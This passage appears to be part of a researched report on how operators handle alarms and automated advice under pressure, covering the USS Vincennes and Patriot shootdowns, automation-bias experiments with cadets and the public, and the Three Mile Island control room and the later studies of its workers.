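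A larger study of a different nuclear decision found that adding an option to the list can push people towards using the weapons. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults about an imaginary war with Iran. Participants could continue a ground war that the United States expected to win, at the cost of American troops, or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. One group first considered a strike that would kill two million civilians, and 27.6 percent supported it. The researchers then added a strike that would kill 100,000. Support for a nuclear strike of either size rose to 40.0 percent, as 169 people who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike, which one of them called "kind of like a bargain".

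Participants in the other group saw the smaller strike first, and adding the larger one barely changed their total support for nuclear use, which rose from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. So a worse alternative did not automatically make the smaller strike attractive. People switched to supporting nuclear use mainly when the new option seemed a milder way to do something they had just rejected. Every list in this study included a non-nuclear option, which suggests that adding "do not launch" to a president's options would not cancel the influence of the others.

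Neither survey reproduced an alarm. The participants in the Iran study were members of the public who answered online, without a siren, a countdown or any doubt about whether the facts they were given were true. Their answers show how people compare terrible options, which is relevant to an operator only when the operator has to choose from a list someone else wrote. There is also little other research to compare them with. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) identified 256 studies since the end of the Cold War and found that the field still consisted largely of scattered, one-off work.

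### From a simulated president to a real one

Participants in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation may have been more willing to launch than a president would be, because they knew nobody would die, or less willing, because they knew their country and families were not under attack. Researchers cannot determine from a virtual-reality simulation which effect is stronger.

The participants also had reason to believe the alarm. An attack is likely in a simulation of a nuclear crisis, so people who volunteer for one expect it and may treat warnings about false alarms as background detail. A president who knew about the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 would have much better reason to suspect an error. Some participants may have launched because they correctly judged that this kind of simulation was likely to include an attack.

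A president would have familiar advisers, perhaps some rehearsal, and years of experience with other grave decisions. These advantages may not be large. Brzezinski was an experienced adviser, and by his own account he was about to recommend retaliation against an attack that did not exist. But researchers cannot measure how much such experience helps from a sample of students and policy staff.

The project's origins are another reason to want the full counts. Global Zero, which campaigns for the elimination of nuclear weapons, helped to design and fund the simulation, and its makers have shown it to legislators and officials who might change nuclear policy. Richard Burt, a former American arms negotiator, said that people "come out a changed person". The simulation may still be accurate, but designers who want to show how frightening the present system is make many small choices about the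 shouting, the clock and the papers on the desk, and each could affect how many people launch.

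## Air-defence crews with seconds to decide: USS Vincennes and Patriot

An air-defence crew that believes it is under attack can destroy an aircraft within minutes, without going through levels of command like those between Petrov and a Soviet launch. American crews have made fatal errors in this position. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread largely correct data and shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets after their computers wrongly reported incoming missiles.

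### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that also served military aircraft. The Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. Its Aegis combat system, which combined radar with computers and displays, detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles. About seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles struck the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

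The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn knocked books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew tracked threats.

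The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily to 13,500 feet inside its assigned air corridor. Its transponder, which answers radio queries about identity, sent a code in Mode III, the mode civil aircraft use. But Rogers's crew told him it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

The F-14 label came from a real signal from another source. The crewman responsible for identification selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the airliner, but the unit that queried transponders stayed set to the area around the airport. It briefly picked up a Mode II code, a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought that a military aircraft on the ground had probably sent the code and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried it to the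 ship.

The crewman announced a possible F-14, and another attached the label "F-14" to the aircraft's track on the large shared screens. The crew's guess appeared there alongside the radar data, so it would have looked like confirmation to anyone who checked the screens.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that decision to people. An operator had first classed the aircraft as "unknown-assumed enemy". The crew had correct figures for its height and speed and a correct transponder code, but had to work out for themselves what these meant. Some later accounts blame the crew for rejecting a correct machine verdict, which the investigation does not support. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), for example, says that Aegis correctly identified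 a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

### Why the crew reported a descent

The altitude reports to Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who passed radar information to the decision-makers, began reporting that it was descending. He repeated this whenever the ship's internal circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. According to Crowe, Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

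Three other members of the crew later recalled altitudes that together would describe a descent:

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

Some of these memories may date from after the missiles hit. The investigators traced one supervisor's figure of 7,800 feet to a reading taken 33 seconds after impact, when the aircraft was falling into the sea.

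A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that once the coordinator was sure an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The investigation also offers simpler explanations. He may have read out only the distance, which really was falling, and his listeners may have taken it for altitude, because "fourteen, thirteen, twelve" sounds like a descent to someone thinking in thousands of feet. Or he may have confused the two numbers on his screen.

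These explanations are compatible, because people who expect an attack are less likely to notice a mistake that seems to confirm it. Laboratory findings that stress makes thinking more rigid are also consistent with this account. But the medical team arrived after the hearings had closed, and investigators wrote only that stress "may have played a major role". A single incident is too little evidence to distinguish the effects of stress from a simple misreading.

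A quick check would have caught the error, whatever its cause. Rogers had put an experienced officer beside him to advise on air threats. That officer's console showed the aircraft climbing, but he passed on the reports of a descent without looking at it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Three other people on watch supported the coordinator, but Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached their view independently. If they were repeating what they had heard on the circuit, their agreement added no more evidence than the extra missiles on Petrov's screen.

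The ship's organization had made such a check less likely. The adviser was also relaying reports to headquarters by radio. The officer in the usual air-defence post was inexperienced, and the medical team thought the coordinator had taken a leading role because he saw that officer as weak. A 1992 thesis, held in the Black Vault archive of declassified documents, explains the shootdown by organizational and contextual factors, whereas other studies of the time focused on stress.

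The equipment also made altitude harder to check. The large screens could not show it, so an officer had to find it among the other figures on a small console display. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed". *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of military accidents, argues that this test is too narrow, because software can meet every technical requirement and still fail the people who use it. The investigation's own recommendations, which included changes to the displays, support that argument.

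### Signs that fitted both an airliner and an attack

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the Aegis system. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe considered it unlikely that any one mistake had been decisive. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified and possibly hostile contact closing on the ship and ignoring its warnings.

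But the signs Crowe relied on were weak evidence of an attack. The aircraft did not answer the warnings, but the investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to monitor the emergency frequency. Even if he was listening, he might not have known the warnings were for him, because they did not clearly identify which aircraft the ship was calling. The ship detected no radar signals from the aircraft, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off, and the ship had also failed to detect the airliner's weather radar. The aircraft was three to four nautical miles from the centre of its corridor, but the corridor was 20 nautical miles wide.

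Rogers's experience in the Gulf also gave him a misleading base rate. In the month before the shootdown, American ships there made 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A challenged aircraft from Iran therefore seemed very likely to be military. But crews mainly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area's Oman control centre in a single week. Bandar Abbas alone had ten civilian departures scheduled that day, including Flight 655, which left 27 minutes late.

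An officer on the Vincennes called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. Rogers also held his fire when the aircraft passed 20 nautical miles, the distance at which he had planned to shoot. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, two crew members judged it was a pilgrim flight. Their captain decided it was no threat, partly because of its path relative to his ship. The crew of the Sides was not in a gun battle, so it had less reason to expect an attack and could wait with less risk.

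The false account persisted after the engagement. The Vincennes crew reported that they had destroyed a descending F-14. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists the errors in Crowe's first public account, which described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's report corrected all three points.

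### Changes to displays and the study of stress

The investigators and reviewers recommended changes aimed at specific errors. An altitude reading on the large screen, perhaps with the word "ascending" or "descending", would let everyone check a claim that an aircraft was descending. Making the transponder query follow the selected aircraft would prevent the mix-up that produced the F-14 label. Crowe wanted a senior air-defence officer to confirm important reports, especially those that arrived just before firing.

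Fogarty also wanted crews to practise holding their fire. He suggested that some drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, close to simulated enemies. Crews that train only against attackers learn to treat every approaching aircraft as hostile, which is dangerous in a sea that hundreds of civilian flights cross each day.

Fogarty and Crist both asked the Navy to study combat stress on computerized warships, and Crist suggested measuring how well overloaded people performed in battle simulations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

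The Navy's research programme on the subject, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), worked on both training and displays. The 1988 investigation came before the programme and cannot show how much either helped, but it does suggest that a fair test of such work has to count two kinds of error. A crew that becomes slower to fire will shoot down fewer airliners but may also stop fewer real attacks. Telling people to check may not be enough, since Skitka's students made as many errors when the word "Verify" accompanied each instruction as when it did not.

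### A Tornado classified as a missile

Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar and computers to detect aircraft and missiles and can fire at them with little human involvement. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both crew members.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent to base, a symbol on the battery crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the track's identity and got no reply. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they fired.

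The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria catch more kinds of missile but also match more friendly aircraft, so a smaller share of alarms are true.

The identity query could not independently confirm the alarm, because the computer had already used the lack of a reply as evidence that the track was a missile. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The fault therefore contributed to the alarm and also made the check on it fail.

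The crew lacked other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. They also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identity query. The inquiry thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a complete power failure in the transponder would also have prevented a reply to that query.

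Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had concentrated on general types of threat rather than on recognizing false alarms, even though the Navy's investigators had seen 15 years earlier that crews needed practice with harmless targets.

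The Vincennes crew would have done better to look at the machine's data, and the Patriot crew to doubt the machine's classification. General advice to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would therefore have helped only one of the crews. Both needed to check a label, "F-14" or "missile", against how the aircraft was moving. This was harder for the Patriot crew, because the evidence against the label would have become clear only if they had waited for part of the one minute they had.

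### An order to get ready

The second Patriot shootdown involved a misunderstanding of what the system would do next. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look.

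Interference between radars then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired immediately. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) reports that the pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly.

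In this accident, the director may have wanted more time to judge the alarm, but his order removed the safeguard that was giving him that time. The accident therefore can't be explained simply by a crew believing a wrong classification. Hawley writes that the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that meant in the heat of the moment. Operators in this position need to know what each command will make the machine do, as well as how often its alarms are true.

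### How the Army came to trust Patriot

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because the system would operate only in a nuclear war. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks. Hawley's early studies found that its rules were "brittle" in these conditions, or unreliable in unusual situations. When the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

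That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of an interception. Hawley writes that the Army came home praising itself and placed unwarranted trust in the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports that Patriot had nearly hit friendly aircraft. He warned against this in 1992, without effect.

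That war had also provided a reason to distrust the system when it raised no alarm. *Machine Failing* describes how a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot system failed to intercept it. A timing error in the software had grown worse during long continuous operation. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

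By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven ballistic missile engagements in the 2003 war struck friendly aircraft. In 2004 the general who ran the Army's air-defence school asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that supervising an automatic system is a different job from controlling one by hand, and that the Army had not prepared its crews for it. Hawley was an expert who had opposed the policy for years and so had an interest in this conclusion, but the British inquiry independently found the same fault in the crews' training.

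### What happened to the crews

The published inquiries looked for causes and did not follow the crews' health, so they show little about how the operators were affected afterwards. One man on the Vincennes, who remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, told investigators, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." The remark suggests that the memory troubled him, but it is not enough to judge his wellbeing or the crew's.

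The inquiries cover blame in more detail. Crist issued a letter of censure to Rogers's air-defence adviser for failing to check the reports. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, the Defense Secretary agreed, and nobody on the Vincennes faced discipline. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair. He wrote that the board was judging with hindsight and that both Patriot crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

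### Two experiments in aircraft recognition

Investigators study only the cases that end badly, so these accidents don't show how often people accept wrong advice about a target. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this in an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

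After five untimed practice rounds, each person saw ten pictures with some of those features partly or fully hidden, and had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice, and they could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly chose whether the advice was right.

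People changed their answers after 23 percent of the suggestions. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

This is weak evidence of automation bias. The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, where guessing would have produced 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to a supposedly well-trained adviser. The fall at the top of the curve is based on only the 25 participants who answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

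In 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using the easier pictures, which participants could identify without help. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group.

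Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for practice scores, background in AI, age and sex.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 percent of trials when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. This is the best evidence that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, although the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

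The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate how much people distrusted the AI, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. The number of trials suggests that they included trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, people who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as rejecting correct advice.

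It is also unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches its students about AI, but the cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice compared with 52 percent for the public, and people who can do a task well need less advice. Adjusting for practice scores makes skill less likely to explain the whole difference. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries, while the cadets attended a single American academy.

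### From a survey to a gun battle

The cadets' results may not predict what the same people would do under fire. A wrong answer in the survey had no consequences for them, whereas the crews in the Gulf and Kuwait believed they would die if they wrongly decided to wait. That danger gives operators a reason to act on an alarm they only half believe, and a survey taken in safety cannot measure how strong that reason is.

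The order of events also differed. Survey participants had to form their own judgement before they saw the advice, which gave them something to compare it with. The Patriot crew began with a missile symbol and had a minute to find a reason to reject it. If stress makes people less flexible, it may strengthen whichever belief comes first, which was the participant's own judgement in the survey but the machine's verdict in Kuwait.

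Participants in the survey also worked alone with one adviser, while Rogers, on the Vincennes, got his information from colleagues he trusted, over a crowded circuit and during another fight. A cadet who is good at rejecting a computer's wrong advice might still believe an experienced shipmate who has misread the screen.

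## The control room at Three Mile Island

Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Within minutes, more than 100 alarms had gone off in the control room. The operators' main problem was finding the few signs that the reactor was losing its cooling water among alarms that were of little use. False alarms were a smaller problem, because the plant had shut itself down and many of its readings were abnormal. The operators took more than two hours to stop the leak, and by then water no longer covered the top of the reactor core.

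### A light that tracked the command

When the pumps stopped, the reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded. The pressure rose until a relief valve opened, as designed, to let out steam. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive decay kept heating the fuel, so it still needed cooling water.

The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had moved.

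The crew made an error of reliance when they assumed all was well because the light gave no sign of trouble. Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators on duty, later told the commissioners that operators needed a direct measure of a valve's position.

A second instrument misled the operators. They judged how much water the system held by the level in the pressurizer, a tank with water at the bottom and steam at the top. Its level and pressure usually moved together. During the accident, steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water into the tank, so the level rose while the system was losing water. George Kunder, a senior engineer who arrived at about 4:45, testified that he had never seen a high level with low pressure.

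The plant's automatic safety system responded correctly. Two minutes into the accident, it started two large pumps that added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But the operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. About two and a half minutes later, Frederick shut off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the crew had left the pumps alone.

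The students in Skitka's flight experiment followed a computer when their other instruments contradicted it, but the operators at Three Mile Island overruled a correct automatic action because they trusted a gauge. Advice to rely less on automation would not have made this accident less likely.

### Reading 100 alarms

Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, told the President's Commission that he would have liked to have "thrown away the alarm panel", because it gave the crew no useful information. The Commission found that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant alarms or pick out the important ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed, losing some of the record.

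A crew cannot work through such a list in time. If an operator needed five seconds to read and understand each alarm, 100 alarms would take more than eight minutes. Frederick cut back the emergency water about four and a half minutes into the accident. The five-second figure is invented, and it is optimistic for an operator who also has to run the plant.

Many of the 100 alarms had a common cause, like the five missile reports on Petrov's screen, so they did not amount to 100 separate pieces of evidence. When a reactor shuts down, its turbine stops, its steam supply falls and its temperatures and pressures change, and each change can set off its own alarms. An operator who already knew that the reactor had shut down learned almost nothing from these alarms.

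The panel was hard to read even on an ordinary day. One shift supervisor testified that it had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Lit alarms were therefore normal, and operators had to remember which ones were new. The President's Commission said in its overview that the control room might be adequate for normal operation but was seriously deficient in an accident.

Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, recognized during the design stage that there could be too many alarms but never solved the problem. An operator complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility that ran the plant changed nothing.

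### Signs the crew saw and explained away

The flood of alarms is only part of the explanation, because the crew noticed several signs of the leak and misread them.

| Time | Sign of a leak | How the crew responded |
|---|---|---|
| First two hours | The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F | They put it down to heat left from the valve's brief opening |
| 4:11 | An alarm showed high water in the sump of the reactor building | They did not know where the water came from, and later stopped pumping it out in case it was radioactive |
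| 4:20 | Instruments counted more neutrons than normal in the core | They did not recognize this as a sign of steam |
| Shortly after 5:00 | The main coolant pumps shook violently | They feared for the pumps and shut them down |

The drain pipe's temperature gave the most direct evidence of whether the relief valve was open. One emergency procedure stated that 200°F meant it was. But that valve or another one had been leaking slightly for some time, and William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of around 200°F from before the accident. The operators had in effect learned to disregard the threshold. Zewe recalled seeing about 230°F that morning, which he thought reasonable for a pipe that had just carried steam.

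His explanation was plausible for the first few minutes but became less so with time, because a pipe below a closed valve should cool down. Checking whether the temperature was falling would have given the crew evidence that did not depend on the misleading light.

Eight minutes into the accident, the crew found a second fault. Two closed valves were keeping emergency water from the steam generators. A maintenance tag had covered one of the lights that would have shown this, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. The closed valves did not significantly affect the outcome, but the operators had to deal with them while missing a more serious problem.

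The testimony gives only limited support to the idea that stress made the crew persist in a wrong explanation, although stressed people in laboratory studies do switch less readily between explanations. Frederick said he had felt the plant was stable until the trouble with the coolant pumps began, a little more than an hour into the accident. If he remembered correctly, he did not think the situation was out of control when the crew made its most damaging decision, to cut back the emergency water.

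An earlier incident suggests that training and instruments mattered more. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another American plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators also saw the pressurizer level rise and interfered with the emergency water. They were luckier, because their reactor was running at only 9 percent power and the leak ended after about 20 minutes. Two crews made the same mistake about 18 months apart, so one crew's nerves are an unlikely explanation. Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both investigated, but neither told other plants what the operators should have done.

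The alarm flood probably delayed the diagnosis, but fewer alarms might not have saved the core. The operators would still have had a light suggesting the valve was closed, a gauge suggesting the system was full, and training to act on the gauge.

The crew finally closed a backup valve at 6:22 and stopped the leak. Accounts differ on whose idea it was. A representative of the manufacturer asked about the valve in a telephone conference shortly after six. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but he also testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. If either of the first two accounts is right, the idea came from someone who had not spent two hours with the alarms and was less committed to the first diagnosis.

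### The operators afterwards

The commissioners asked Faust and Frederick how the accident had affected them. Faust said that of course it had, and that he had changed his telephone number. Reporters had pursued both men in the first weeks. Frederick avoided interviews because he thought people would misunderstand a technical account, and Faust complained that journalists had taken quotations out of context. Neither planned to leave the plant, though Faust said he might be forced to.

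Both men spoke of the attention that followed the accident, and neither described lasting distress about the alarms. But they were testifying in public, while still employed at the plant, to a body that was examining their mistakes, which might have made them reluctant to discuss their health.

### A survey of the plant's workers

*The impact of the accident at the Three Mile Island* (Kasl, Chisholm and Eskenazi, 1981) compared the wellbeing of 324 workers from the plant with that of 298 from Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant about 40 miles away. The researchers interviewed the workers by telephone about six months after the accident and analysed supervisors and other staff separately.

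The Three Mile Island workers felt they had received more radiation during the accident and that this exposure had endangered their health. They reported more uncertainty and conflict at the time. More than 40 percent had wanted to leave the area but stayed because of their work. Few had coped by seeing a doctor, taking drugs or drinking more. When interviewed, they were much less satisfied with their jobs and much less certain of keeping them.

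In the second part of the study, Kasl and colleagues found that the Three Mile Island workers recalled more periods of anger, extreme worry and extreme upset during the accident, as well as more physical symptoms of stress. Some of these feelings and symptoms persisted six months later. The workers also felt much more tension in their jobs, and supervisors had lower self-esteem at work.

Dohrenwend, Dohrenwend and colleagues (1979), in *Technical Staff Analysis Report on Behavioral Effects*, had already given the President's Commission early results, with Kasl and Chisholm among the researchers. These covered 305 workers at Three Mile Island and 258 at Peach Bottom, whom interviewers reached in August and September. The report gives more of the actual figures:

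| Measure | Three Mile Island | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely upset at some time in the six months before the accident | 10% | 11% |
| Extremely upset at some time during the crisis | 28% | 17% |
| Extremely upset at the time of the interview | 16% | 13% |
| Average demoralization score | 12.7 | 10.9 |
| Concern about health (1 to 3, higher is worse) | 1.59 | 1.32 |
| Uncertainty about the future of their occupation (1 to 5, higher is worse) | 2.19 | 1.62 |
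| Perceived public hostility (1 to 10, higher is worse) | 6.60 | 6.26 |
| Thought their employer kept them fully informed about risks | 73% | 85% |

Demoralization here means the distress of people who are in serious difficulty and see no way out. The workers scored higher on average than men in the general population around the plant, who averaged 9.7, but far below men attending local mental health centres, who averaged about 25 and most of whom had chronic disorders. The difference between the two plants came mainly from non-supervisory staff, who averaged 13.8 at Three Mile Island and 11.1 at Peach Bottom. Supervisors at Three Mile Island averaged 10.6.

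The rise in extreme upset was brief for most people. The share of workers who were extremely upset rose by 18 percentage points at Three Mile Island and six at Peach Bottom between the months before the accident and the crisis. By the time of the interviews, the shares at the two plants were only three points apart. Workers described the two earlier periods from memory, and those who knew they had been through a famous accident may have remembered the crisis as worse than it was.

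The comparison may also understate the harm. In the early results, 22 percent of the Peach Bottom workers had been at Three Mile Island during the accident, some of them called in to help, so the comparison group had shared part of the experience the researchers wanted to measure. Only 57 percent of workers at Three Mile Island and 53 percent at Peach Bottom took part. Dohrenwend and colleagues later reached a few of those they had missed, who were no less demoralized than those who had taken part.

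### Alarms, radiation, hostility and jobs

The survey measured how the accident as a whole affected the plant's workforce. Only four men bore the main burden of its first stages, and most of the plant's several hundred employees never had to interpret the alarm panel. The published results do not separate control room operators from other staff or compare people by how many alarms they faced, so they cannot show how much distress the alarms caused.

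Public hostility is a poor explanation for the difference between the plants, because workers at both felt about equally unpopular. It may still have distressed both groups.

Worry about jobs is a more plausible cause. Dohrenwend and colleagues state in their summary that this worry did not differ between the plants, but the body of their report shows that Three Mile Island workers were less certain of their future, and Kasl and colleagues found the same. The early figures were still on the confident side of the scale, so job insecurity is unlikely to have been the only cause.

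Fear of radiation also differed between the plants, and workers who had been on site during the accident were more concerned about their health than those who had not. Roughly half of the Three Mile Island workers believed they had received elevated doses. Yet Kasl and colleagues found that the accident affected workers who lived near the plant no more than those who lived further away, which is some evidence against fear of contamination at home as the cause. The effect was larger for workers with a preschool child, mainly among supervisors. Some workers' strain may therefore have come from a conflict between their duties to the plant and to their families. An operator who has to stay at a console while relatives evacuate would also feel this conflict.

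Workers' trust in their employer remained higher than might be expected. Nearly three-quarters of the Three Mile Island workers believed that the company kept them fully informed about the risks of their work, while less than a third trusted information from state and federal officials. The workers had reason to defend their employer and their industry, so the first figure may be somewhat high. It also measures trust in managers, not in the plant's instruments, and the survey gives no result for whether workers believed their alarms more or less after the accident.

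Later studies found little lasting harm to the plant's workers. The psychiatric researcher Evelyn Bromet directed diagnostic interviews with unionized workers about nine months and about a year after the accident. The interviews showed almost no difference in mental health between workers from Three Mile Island and workers from another Pennsylvania nuclear site. *Correlates of mental health in nuclear and coal-fired power plant workers* (Parkinson and Bromet, 1983) compared 104 Three Mile Island workers with 122 from another nuclear plant and 151 from two coal-fired plants two and a half years after the accident, and found no sign that it had caused long-term psychological difficulties. The coal workers had somewhat more symptoms than the nuclear workers, and stress at work and stress in marriage were each related to distress.

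*The longitudinal mental health impact of Fukushima nuclear disaster exposures* (2016), a study of Japanese nuclear workers, also cites this research as evidence of early distress among Three Mile Island workers and no later difference. The studies used different measures and comparison groups, so they don't show precisely when the workers recovered. A sample of 104 could also miss lasting harm to a few people, including the men in the control room that morning.

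### Rebuilding the alarm panel

Regulators treated the control room as part of what had gone wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inquiry hired human-factors specialists to assess it, and Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) reported the results in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*. Later that year, the EPRI Journal (1980), a magazine of the American electricity industry's research institute, described many changes under way at nuclear plants, from new instruments to faster operator training.

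The operators suggested practical changes. Faust wanted instruments that measured conditions as close to the core as possible, and the plant added a display of core temperatures after the accident. He also wanted training for several failures at once, since the crew had practised for one at a time. Frederick asked for a written checklist at each shift change, so that the incoming crew would compare the panel with the actual state of the plant.

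These changes give operators better information but do not reduce the number of alarms. To reduce it, control room designers rank alarms, suppress those that follow from a known fault, and set limits on how many an operator should have to handle.

Ranking puts the alarms that need the fastest action, or that warn of the worst consequences, ahead of the rest. At Three Mile Island, a useful ranking would have placed the alarm for water in the reactor building's sump above one for a change in the turbine, which had already stopped. Ranking works only if designers give few alarms the top priority, because if half of 100 alarms have it, the operator still has 50 to read.

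Suppression removes alarms that add nothing to what the operator already knows. Once a reactor has shut down, a computer can hold back the alarms that every shutdown causes. It must still report water in the sump, because a shutdown alone does not put water there.

The drain pipe is a harder case because a hot pipe is normal just after the relief valve opens. A designer who reasoned as Zewe did might therefore suppress its alarm. A better rule would wait a few minutes and sound the alarm only if the pipe had not begun to cool. The rule must also use reliable information. If the computer had been programmed to treat the signal behind the misleading light as proof that the valve was closed, it might have suppressed the evidence that the valve was open.

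EEMUA 191, a common guideline for industrial plants, treats about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in steady operation, and up to ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable. The Three Mile Island crew faced more than 100 alarms in the first minutes, at least ten times the manageable number.

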